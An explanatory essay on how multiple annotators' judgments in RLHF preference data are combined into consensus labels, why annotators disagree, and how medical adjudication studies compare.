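# What adjudicated consensus labels erase from human preference data used for alignment

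## How several human judgments become one preference label

Preference data records people's judgments about which of two language model responses is better. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which comes after a model's initial training on text and makes it more likely to produce responses that people favour. The judges, called annotators, are mostly crowdworkers or contractors, and sometimes experts in a field. They often disagree, for reasons ranging from carelessness to religious belief. The usual training method takes one winner per comparison, so a developer who has collected several judgments needs a rule for combining them. People who later use the dataset often see only the combined result, called a consensus label.

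A single comparison is enough to show what goes missing. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, imagine a user who tells a chatbot about struggling with a loss. Response A is secular and reminds the user that healing takes time. Response B speaks of the strength that faith can bring. Now suppose five annotators mark their preference on a scale from −3 (A is much better) to +3 (B is much better), with no option for a tie. Three of them mildly prefer A and give −1, −1 and −2. The other two strongly prefer B and both give +3. (The marks are invented.)

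### Five rules for a three-to-two split

| Rule | Label for this comparison | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A | The margin, and how strongly two annotators preferred B |
| Averaging the ratings | B, slightly (mean +0.4) | The fact that most annotators chose A |
| Discarding contested items | None | The comparison itself |
| Ruling by a senior arbiter | A or B, as the arbiter judges | All five marks |
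| Discussion until consensus | A or B, as the group settles | Who changed sides, and why |

Here, majority vote and averaging pick opposite winners from the same five marks. Majority vote discards the strength of each annotator's preference. Averaging includes it, but treats one annotator's +3 as equal to three −1s from other people, even though people use scales differently.

Discarding examples that annotators disagree on avoids imposing a label on anyone, but it also changes which topics the dataset covers. If annotators split on most prompts that touch on religion, filtering for agreement leaves very little religion in the dataset.

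The arbiter and the discussion are both forms of adjudication, and unlike arithmetic, they can reveal why people disagreed. The two annotators who chose B may have misread the prompt, for example, and a short conversation would bring that out. But the final label is the same whether a good argument changed their minds or they gave in to a stubborn colleague.

Real pipelines mix these rules. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, uses the same seven-step scale without its midpoint and has three to five annotators mark each comparison. It averages the three most similar marks and rounds the result. In the grief example, this procedure would average −1, −1 and −2 and return −1, "A is slightly better". It would discard the two strong votes for B as outliers.

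A developer can also store the share of votes as a soft label, such as 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, instead of picking a winner. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses this method, which only works where several people have judged the same comparison.

### From labels to a score

The labels go into a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers train it on preference comparisons and then use its scores to steer the language model. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns pairwise contests into ratings. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Then

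P(an annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The chance that an annotator picks A depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 means a 50 percent chance, a gap of 0.41 means 60 percent, and a gap of 2 means 88 percent. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, uses the gap this way. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average of −log P(winner preferred to loser) over the dataset.

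If the dataset stores all five votes on the grief prompt as separate entries, that loss is smallest for the prompt at a gap of 0.41, because three votes favor A and two favor B. If it stores only the majority label, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes.

Even all five votes leave some ambiguity, because the formula gives everybody the same two scores. A 60 percent chance could describe five people who each waver, or three who are sure of A and two who are sure of B. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found that people do waver. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and picked the same side 68 percent of the time. The group was small, and participants were more consistent on preferences they had first marked as strong than on slight ones. Still, a single vote is a noisy measure of even one person's view. In *Lecture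 8*, part of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists what else the one number combines: honesty, tone, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the design of the interface.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

Researchers usually report how far annotators agree, and raw percentages mislead, since two people who guess will agree fairly often. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

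Suppose two annotators judge 100 comparisons and agree on 70. One chose the first response 60 times and the other chose it 50 times. If their choices were independent, both would pick the first response 30 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.5) and the second 20 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.5), so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.4. The correction can be severe when both annotators usually choose the first response. If each chooses it 90 times out of 100, they would agree on 82 comparisons by chance, so 84 agreements give a kappa of only 0.11.

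A variant called weighted kappa penalises a clash between −3 and +3 more than one between −1 and +1. Wang and colleagues found a weighted kappa of 0.489 for their raw marks, which they call moderate. Keeping the three most similar marks and dropping the 10 percent of comparisons where even those were far apart raised it to 0.843. They then removed comparisons whose average rounded to zero, 22 percent of the samples, and reached 0.878, which they read as a sign of good reliability. The increase from 0.489 to 0.878 comes entirely from removing marks, since no annotator changed a judgment. One of their examples of a removed comparison has the marks −1, −1 and +1, which a majority vote would have kept as a win for the first response. High kappa after filtering is some evidence that the remaining labels are clear, but it doesn't show whether the removed ones were mistakes.

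### A fact, a convention or a value

What would make a label correct depends on what the annotators are judging.

Some judgments concern a fact. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. Clicking a link shows whether it works, so anyone who does this should overrule the majority. Voting can still help where checking is hard. If each annotator is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five is right about 68 percent of the time and a majority of twenty-five about 85 percent. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, the classic argument for trusting a vote on a factual question. When annotators are right less than half the time, as they may be with attractive falsehoods, adding more of them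 makes the majority less likely to be right.

Other judgments apply a convention, a rule set for the task. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. So the same person could correctly label the same pair A in one setting and B in the other. The correct label is the one that fits the rule, and whoever wrote the rule decides what it means. When two careful annotators disagree about a convention, the rule probably has a gap, which its author can fill.

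The grief prompt is different again, because it asks for a preference that rests on values. No further fact about the two responses would show that the three annotators who chose A are right. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between responses that leaned towards secular or traditional values, or towards self-expression or security. Preferences varied widely within every country. A label can correctly record what one annotator prefers, or what share of a population prefers B, and a developer can use a fair procedure to decide which response the model should give, but neither makes the two annotators who chose B mistaken.

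Adding annotators makes a majority label more reliable on a question of fact, as the jury theorem shows, but the same arithmetic makes majority labels understate how many people hold a minority preference. Suppose 40 percent of a population prefers B on prompts of a certain kind. A majority vote among five randomly chosen annotators will produce the label B about 32 percent of the time, and a vote among twenty-five will produce it about 15 percent of the time.

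Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what role annotators play. They may extend the designers' judgment to new cases, provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or hold some authority to decide as a representative sample of the public. Agreement measures such as kappa suit annotators who stand in for the designers or report facts, since both have a single target to converge on. Coyne argues that these measures don't suit community preferences or authority, where there is no reason to expect agreement. For community preferences, the share of votes is the right thing to keep.

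Whether a majority label has authority is a harder question. Majority rule is a familiar way to settle disputes, and Coyne accepts that it can bind the losers, particularly if they have a chance to win other votes. A developer could therefore defend label A as a legitimate decision about the model's behaviour without claiming that B was wrong. That defence requires a representative pool of annotators and some willingness by the developer to accept the outcome.

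Many developers might be tempted to treat everything as convention. The company decides how its model should respond to grief, writes it down, and annotators apply it. This makes clear who is choosing, and it makes the two votes for B errors by definition, but the label no longer measures human preference in any wider sense. In practice, the single question "which response is better?" mixes all these targets, and Coyne recommends splitting it into separate questions with a suitable procedure for each.

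### What public datasets keep

Often only one person judged each comparison, so there was no disagreement to resolve. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, say the major public preference datasets either used a single annotator per item or reduced several judgments to one consensus label. For InstructGPT, one contractor labelled most comparisons, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives cost as the reason. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, so one person's ranking could yield up to 36 comparisons. They agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. Anthropic's 2022 data came from crowdworkers who chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and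 counted all the others equally as wins. The researchers' own choices matched those of the crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* had already reported disagreement in 2019, with researchers agreeing among themselves about 60 percent of the time when picking the best of four texts.

When only one annotator judges each comparison, nobody can tell afterwards which comparisons people would have disagreed on. The labels can still reflect the overall split in the annotator pool. If the developer assigns annotators at random from a pool in which 40 percent prefer B, about 40 percent of the labels on similar prompts will be B.

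When several people judge the same item, the common ways to combine their judgments are voting, averaging and filtering. MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, has two crowdworkers and two experts judge each one, and its official label is a majority vote, as *ResponseRank* (2025) notes. Even-numbered groups can tie. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1 percent of items. Depending on the tie-breaking rule, the experts' label and the crowd's label had opposite winners on 2.5 to 29.8 percent of comparisons. On items where each pair agreed, so no tie-break was needed, the figure was 9.2 percent. Yet both sets of labels ranked the six models in the dataset identically, so the ranking alone would not have revealed these disagreements.

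HelpSteer2, the parent of the Nvidia dataset above, at first offered only average scores. According to Xu and colleagues, a later update added the individual annotations. Filtering can be much stricter than Nvidia's. *HPSv3* (2025), which concerns preferences between images, had 9 to 19 annotators judge each pair and set no fixed standard for them because taste is subjective. It then trained only on pairs with more than 95 percent confidence among annotators. If confidence here means share of votes, even one dissenter among nineteen annotators would exclude a pair. *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of when a model should apply a user's remembered preferences, kept only items on which three annotators were unanimous. The cases it excluded included formatting styles that some annotators found readable and others thought unsuitable for formal writing. That makes sense for a test that needs clear answers,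 but the excluded cases look more like differences of taste than mistakes.

Formal adjudication is harder to find. *EditScore* (2025), on image editing, has pairs of experts discuss their rankings, and reports that a single pair's rankings matched the majority vote of the full expert group more than 97 percent of the time. Discussion therefore reproduced the majority view with fewer experts, which is useful if the majority was right. Other pipelines appear to adjudicate but sometimes don't. In the multilingual benchmark behind *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026), on 10.6 percent of prompts the two annotators disagreed and the available third pass never ran. The software kept the first annotator's label in 98.7 percent of those cases, and the released labels don't show that this happened.

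### Human preferences beside AI feedback in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several inputs to training. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers. In the same card, Anthropic says later training aims for behaviour that fits Claude's constitution, the company's written account of how the model should act. Its Alignment Science Blog describes aligning Claude with documents based on that constitution, demonstrations of good responses and a range of reinforcement learning environments. OpenAI gives less detail. Its system card for GPT-5.6 mentions information from users, human trainers and researchers. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists user interactions, synthetic data and material from vendors and professionals, with no separate entry for preference comparisons. Neither company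 explains in these passages how it settles disagreements between annotators.

AI feedback, in which a model does the judging, mostly moves the problem elsewhere. When a model applies written principles, whoever wrote them makes most of the value choices. When a model imitates human labels, it starts from labels in which somebody has already resolved the disagreements. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used human-verified preferences to guide large-scale labelling by language models, and concedes that "some preferences are inherently ill-defined or non-universal". The choice of humans still matters with AI judges. Jha tested three and found that each agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

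A developer may well need a single decision in the end. Courts do too, but Xu and colleagues point out that judges rule by majority and still record their dissents. Resolving a disagreement in preference data can remove an error or a difference in values, and the dataset contains the same label, A, in both cases. If the two annotators who chose B had misread the grief prompt, the majority label corrected a mistake. If they understood it, knew everything the others knew, heard the arguments and still chose B, the label removed a difference in values.

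## Why annotators disagree about model responses

Even a dataset that stores all five marks on the grief prompt doesn't record why two people preferred B. Researchers who study disagreement usually have to reconstruct its causes afterwards. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, sorts the causes by where they arise: in the material (an ambiguous prompt), in the task (vague instructions), or in the annotators (their backgrounds, tastes and mistakes). These causes can also combine. If an ambiguous sentence splits annotators by age or politics, it's hard to say whether the sentence or the people produced the disagreement.

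*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the individual annotations behind two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It counts a comparison as diverging when annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless none of them had more than a slight preference. By that definition, 39 percent of comparisons diverged in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

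The gap between the datasets is hard to interpret because their annotators had different tasks. MultiPref's annotators compared two responses side by side. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred a preference from the difference between the scores, counting one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one.

### Ten causes, coded by hand

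Zhang, Wang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging comparisons from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three of them then coded another 50 comparisons from each dataset to measure their agreement. The table shows the share of diverging comparisons to which they assigned each cause.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
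| Task | Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | An answer against a refusal | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
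| Errors | Mistakes, fabrications, garbled output | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160 percent because one comparison can have several causes of disagreement. Some of the examples are ordinary requests. One user asks whether gold or silver makes a better necklace for a gift, and gets one response of 356 words and another of 53. Another user types "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a kind of database). This request can fairly be read in two ways, and one response describes itself as a server while the other plays along and shows a command prompt.

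The coders agreed only moderately. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when a match required exactly the same set of causes. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that here gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. The samples were also so small that a frequency of 4 percent represents two to four comparisons, so the table supports broad claims, such as that length comes up more often than safety, but not much finer ones.

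### Tastes, unclear requests and values

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences explain most disagreements better than annotator error does. They report that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt influence over 75 percent of disagreements. This is good evidence against treating the losing vote as a mistake, but weaker evidence that disagreement reflects values, at least of the kind that divide people over the grief prompt.

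Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Two annotators who want 53 and 356 words about necklaces weigh brevity and thoroughness differently, which is technically a difference in values. But it is a minor one, and a setting for shorter answers would satisfy both. Unclear prompts cause a different kind of disagreement. If one annotator read the database request as a question and the other read it as a game, each may be right about the request they had in mind, and the model could have asked the user which was meant.

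Disputes over refusals look more like moral disagreement. Safety concerns and clashes between two refusals account for 16 and 20 percent in MultiPref but never appear in HelpSteer2's sample. The most likely explanation is the choice of prompts, since MultiPref includes some from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which give a model reason to refuse. The annotator pools were also narrow. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 crowdworkers, all based in the United States, and MultiPref used 189 people fluent in English. Everyday requests judged by people in one country will produce few disagreements over values. These percentages are therefore not a reliable estimate of how much human disagreement in general is about values.

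Another problem is that the coders were guessing at annotators' motives. An annotator who picks the shorter response may like brevity or may have tired of reading the longer one.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, try to work around this problem by looking for patterns in many labels from the same person. They used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the safety of a chatbot's responses in 350 conversations. For each annotator, they fitted a short set of rules that predicts their labels from features of the conversation, such as "the model changes the subject". They compared those rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

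Some annotators misread the task and called a conversation unsafe whenever the user had said something harmful, even if the model responded well. The instructions were to judge only the model's response. Other annotators objected when the model dodged a harmful remark instead of correcting it. The experts labeled dodges as safe, but the policy didn't specify whether dodging was good enough. Oesterling and colleagues call this ambiguity in the policy and recommend clarifying it. They also acknowledge that ambiguity is hard to separate from value differences, because whoever writes the missing rule has to decide how much it matters if a model politely leaves a harmful remark unchallenged.

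### Answers without a preference behind them

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) object to the assumption that a vote expresses a preference. People who average votes and people who want to preserve minority votes both tend to assume this, but survey researchers have doubted it for sixty years.

Some disagreement may come from non-attitudes, answers that people with no opinion give because somebody asked. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when the same people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. Similarly, an annotator who must rate a routine greeting from 1 to 100 has to enter a number even if they have no opinion about it.

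People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they make different choices depending on whether a treatment is described as having a 90 percent survival rate or a 10 percent mortality rate, although the information is the same. Ghafouri and colleagues think constructed preferences carry some signal because they reveal what a person finds relevant. But the answer may not hold in another context.

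Annotators also interpret the same word differently. "Helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. On the grief prompt, these readings alone could divide annotators with identical values. Repeating the question won't expose this, because each annotator will keep answering their own version of it. The developer has to ask what annotators took the word to mean, or look for groups that respond differently to the same items.

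In this account, genuine preferences stay fairly stable over time and when the question is reworded. They also fit with the person's related opinions and predict what the person actually chooses. Ghafouri and colleagues treat all of this as a matter of degree.

In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, researchers found 44 cases in which the same annotator rated the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart, with an average gap of 35. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One annotator scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one could fairly call either balanced or evasive. Four other cases looked like confusion or careless reading, and one looked like a real but unsettled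 view about whether a chatbot should agree with a political statement.

These cases show that the phenomenon exists but not how common it is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of what anyone could plausibly care about. They put every greeting in the non-attitude class, reasoning that no one has a stable view about greetings. That's probably right, though the annotator may have been comparing the greeting with other replies seen the same day.

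The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, and found three. On those pairs, an annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

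That swing is hard to defend. But the whole group also rated the two reactor prompts differently, averaging 80 and 65, and many annotators may have seen a difference that the one researcher who matched the pair did not, so the 17 percent probably includes some people who were reading closely.

### What happens when inconsistent annotators are dropped

If some answers are noise, it could be reduced by dropping the annotators who produce most of it. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label on 18.6 percent of PluriHarms prompts, which would suggest that consensus labels are fragile.

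The headline figure seems to combine two results, unless it rests on a smaller set of prompts. The researchers split annotators at the median on a measure of inconsistency. For each of 150 prompts, they repeatedly drew five annotators and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 prompts (11.3 percent), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Adding the two gives 18.7 percent.

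Labels in PluriHarms are unusually easy to flip because Li and colleagues wanted borderline cases and took 64 percent of their prompts from the middle three steps of an eleven-step scale of harm. When opinion is almost evenly divided, almost any change in the annotators can change the majority label. Labels should flip less often in a dataset with more clear cases.

The measure of inconsistency is a bigger worry. Since PluriHarms has no repeated items, Ghafouri and colleagues could not use repetition. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and computed

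inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / expected variance in random groups of that person's ratings

A value far below 1 means the person's ratings cluster by theme. A value near 1 means the theme doesn't help predict the rating, which the paper treats as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

But suppose two annotators each rate five prompts about weapons and five about finance. One gives every weapons prompt about 85 and every finance prompt about 20, whatever the details, so her score is close to 0. The other rates each prompt on what it actually requests, and gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 within both themes. His score is about 1, so he counts as the inconsistent one, and a filter would drop him first. Yet he may well be the better annotator, because PluriHarms was built to contain both mild and severe versions of similar requests, which gives a careful reader plenty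 to distinguish within a theme.

Filtering out inconsistent annotators probably doesn't remove a demographic minority. Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower harm ratings, and that people who had experienced more online abuse gave higher ones, but personal traits alone explained only 2.3 percent of the variation in ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and similar traits hardly predict who scores as inconsistent, so dropping those people should leave the demographic mix roughly as it was.

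Filtering out inconsistent annotators can remove a viewpoint, though. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and across individuals the correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as a sign that permissive judgments are often unstable and pull the aggregate down. But if the measure partly picks out people who judge case by case, the filter removes permissive people because they distinguish between cases. A developer who checked only the remaining pool's balance of age and gender wouldn't notice. A quality filter applied before the vote can therefore determine in advance who loses from majority labels.

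A filter based on repeated items would be easier to defend, because it measures only whether each annotator rates the same item consistently. The developer should still compare the average ratings of the annotators the filter keeps and those it drops. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

### The same items in a different format

Some disagreement may come from how a developer asks the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 items from Anthropic's 2022 data, split evenly between its helpfulness and harmlessness sets. Their 33 annotators were students on a graduate computer science course. Each item went to two students, who judged it in two formats at different times. In one format, they rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses,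 chose one or neither, and marked whether the winner was a little or much better.

Overall agreement was about the same in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. Developers often prefer comparisons because they expect them to be more reliable, but this experiment did not support that expectation.

Surprisingly, the items that annotators sharply disagreed on were mostly different in the two formats. Sharp disagreements, of three points or more, made up about 10 percent of the ratings and 13 percent of the comparisons. Only about a quarter of the items sharply disputed in one format were also sharply disputed in the other, and the size of the disagreement on an item correlated at 0.2 across formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are "universally ambiguous". The overlap expected by chance is roughly 10 to 15 percent, so some items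 do seem to be harder than others, but the effect is modest.

The students often disagreed with themselves as well as with each other. A student's ratings and comparisons favoured the same response (or neither) 60 percent of the time. Two students using the same format agreed 54 percent of the time on ratings and 59 percent on comparisons. Kappa was 0.50 for a student's agreement with themselves and about 0.4 for agreement between students.

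The experiment can't quite show that format caused all of the shift between formats, because no student repeated the same format. Some of the shift is likely to be the ordinary inconsistency that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found when people repeated identical comparisons. The instructions also deliberately left "quality" undefined, so students could judge it by a different standard each time.

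When the question is more precise, different annotators may find the same items difficult. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers studies in which people and language models classified texts using a codebook, a written set of definitions. On texts that divided two human coders, models agreed much less with a third coder. They also disagreed more with one another, and most were more likely to change their answer after a small change in the prompt. This suggests that the disagreement came mostly from particular texts, or from how the codebook applied to them. Dsouza and Kovatchev had found hardly any link between the items that divided people and the items that divided models, but they used models of at most 8 billion parameters and asked about quality in general. Both results are probably right for their own kind of task. Preference data mostly comes from tasks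 closer to Dsouza and Kovatchev's, where the question is loosely defined, which is a reason not to read much into a single disputed vote.

### A practical test for a value difference

To find out whether a particular dispute is about values, a developer can check whether each annotator gives the same answer when asked again and when the wording changes. The developer can also check whether the annotators know the same facts, whether they understand the task in the same way, and whether each can give a reason for their answer.

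MultiPref has a good case to try this on. A user asks what concepts the model would use in a video game whose objective is to overthrow the US government. One response apologises and refuses. The other calls it a fascinating question and starts discussing politics and psychology. Suppose that Ruth prefers the refusal and Carl prefers the answer. (Both are invented.)

The developer first shows the annotators the same comparison in a later session, with the responses in the opposite order. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. If Ruth picks the other response the second time, her original vote was weak evidence of anything. She may still have values on the matter, since people who feel torn also waver.

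The next step is to reword the prompt without changing the request, such as "Suggest ideas for a game where the player tries to bring down the government in Washington." If Ruth's objection disappears, she may have been reacting to the word "overthrow". Changing the target to an imaginary kingdom would not work for this check, because she might have good reasons to care whether the target is real.

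Annotators may also disagree about the facts. Ruth may believe that the answer contains advice a real plotter could use. Someone with relevant knowledge can read it and tell her whether it does. If she changes her mind, the disagreement was about a fact and the developer can correct it. Carl may have skimmed past a paragraph that would have worried him.

Ruth may also have thought she was enforcing a safety policy while Carl was picking the response he would like to receive. Asking each of them to restate the task in their own words would reveal this, and the remedy is clearer instructions. But a developer can take that remedy too far. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe researchers who defined television violence so strictly that their coders agreed very well, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the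 crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Instructions that specify exactly when to refuse would make Ruth and Carl agree in much the same way. Kraus and Kroll recommend small pilot studies to find out whether clarifying the instructions resolves a disagreement or whether the task depends on personal judgment.

Finally, the developer asks for reasons. Ruth says that an assistant shouldn't help turn an attack on an elected government into entertainment. Carl says that fiction has always done this and that adults can handle it. Oesterling and colleagues warn that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision, so it is worth testing the reasons as well as recording them. If Ruth's stated reason is the real one, she should accept the answer when the game is about toppling an invented tyrant. If she still wants a refusal, she has another reason, perhaps a general dislike of violent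 games. Oesterling and colleagues checked their fitted rules for AI annotators in a similar way, by editing out the features that supposedly made a text unsafe and seeing whether the label changed.

If Ruth and Carl still disagree after all this, the developer has good grounds for calling it a value difference. Doing the same for every dispute would be expensive, because the disputed 39 percent of MultiPref comes to about 3,900 comparisons. If the hand-coded sample is representative, safety concerns appear in about 16 percent of those, or a little over 600. The developer could more easily start with these and leave disputes over matters like the length of an answer about necklaces for later.

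## What medical adjudication corrects and what it leaves unresolved

Ruth and Carl looked again, checked facts and gave reasons, much as doctors do when they disagree about a scan. Medical researchers have counted how often such discussions change a label and how often they end without a label. In principle, a better test could often settle a medical dispute, so it is easier to tell when a discussion has corrected a mistake.

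### Disease that a majority vote missed

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. Screening programs photograph the back of the eye, and a grader rates each photograph on a five-step scale: none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. The grader has to spot microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessels that look like red dots. In earlier studies, agreement between graders, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.40 to 0.65. That is only somewhat better than the agreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, although the measures aren't strictly comparable.

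In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists independently grade 1,958 photographs. The specialists then reviewed every photograph they had disagreed on, partly in live sessions, until they agreed on a grade. Of the 1,813 photographs clear enough to grade, 210 received a final consensus grade of moderate or worse.

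Individually, the specialists had caught between 74 and 82 percent of those 210. A majority vote of their original grades caught 88.1 percent, and the panel identified the remaining 25 photographs only through discussion. In 22 of these, the majority had seen no retinopathy. The panel discussed only photographs with some disagreement, so at least one specialist must have noticed something in each of them. These cases are the best argument for adjudication, because discussion lets an outvoted specialist point out a lesion to the others.

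Altogether the discussions changed the majority grade on 113 photographs, or 6 percent. They raised it 97 times and lowered it 16 times.

Three ophthalmologists from outside the panel also graded the photographs. Their majority vote differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 of them, and a retina specialist reviewed each of these and assigned a likely reason for the difference.

| Likely reason | Photographs | Consensus grade higher | Consensus grade lower |
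|---|---|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm | 69 (36%) | 63 | 6 |
| Image artifact or real lesion | 39 (20%) | 6 | 33 |
| Hemorrhage or microaneurysm | 30 (16%) | 16 | 14 |
| Extent of lesions | 26 (13%) | 9 | 17 |
| Hemorrhage or not | 19 (10%) | 15 | 4 |
| Other | 10 (5%) | 5 | 5 |

The two most common reasons were that the ophthalmologists overlooked real lesions, which made their grades too low, and that they mistook specks of dust for lesions, which made their grades too high. Both seem to be ordinary mistakes, and a colleague could point them out.

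### A yardstick made by the people it measures

The 88.1 percent figure needs some care because Krause and colleagues scored the specialists' votes against a consensus that the same specialists had produced. Whenever the panel changed its mind, the original vote counted as wrong, whether or not the change was an improvement. The vote would have scored the same if discussion had led the panel to 25 false alarms. The panel never discussed photographs that all three specialists had graded alike, so any mistake they shared became part of the reference standard.

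Still, some evidence for the consensus doesn't depend on the panel's opinion. Dust on a camera lens appears in the same place in photographs of different patients, while blood vessels don't, so anyone can compare the photographs to check that the panel was right to dismiss a speck as dust.

The results from the study's neural network also suggest that the panel was finding small lesions that were really there. Krause and colleagues trained the network to grade retinopathy and varied the resolution of the photographs it received. A microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less in a photograph shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, but it fills about seven at 779 by 779. The researchers measured the network's success by the chance that it would rank a random diseased photograph above a random healthy one. For mild or worse disease, higher resolution raised this chance from 0.952 to 0.984 when the consensus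 supplied the correct answers, but by only about 1 percent when the majority vote did. If the discussions had only produced agreement, the extra detail shouldn't have helped the network match the consensus so much more than the vote. This evidence isn't fully independent, because the researchers had tuned the network on other photographs that specialists had adjudicated in the same way.

### Disputes settled by choosing a definition

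Some of the panel's disagreements were about which rule to apply. The specialists judged whether each photograph showed signs of macular edema, a swelling near the center of the retina, that called for a referral. They looked for hard exudates, which are fatty deposits that leak from damaged vessels. Some specialists counted any exudate within two disc diameters of the center (the disc is where the optic nerve leaves the eye), while the study's protocol counted only those within one. Everyone could see the exudates, so examining the photographs more closely would not have settled the disagreement. The panel adopted the protocol's rule and reassessed every photograph that might be affected.

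The same researchers used the two-diameter rule for the photographs they tuned the network on. An eye with an exudate at one and a half disc diameters would therefore be labeled "refer" in one dataset and "don't refer" in the other, and both labels would be correct.

The retinopathy scale had gaps too. The specialists found that the standard definitions didn't clearly separate moderate from severe disease in some photographs with many hemorrhages. Once they agreed on more precise definitions, many of their disagreements went away. They also said they had worked more precisely than doctors do in everyday practice. The comparison is a little unfair to the three ophthalmologists, who took no part in those discussions. Some of their discrepancies, perhaps especially over the extent of lesions, may be departures from a rule they hadn't been told about.

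### Sleep recordings that stayed disputed

Krause's panel had to continue until it agreed, so the study has no remaining disagreement to examine. *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) used a procedure that let experts finish without agreeing.

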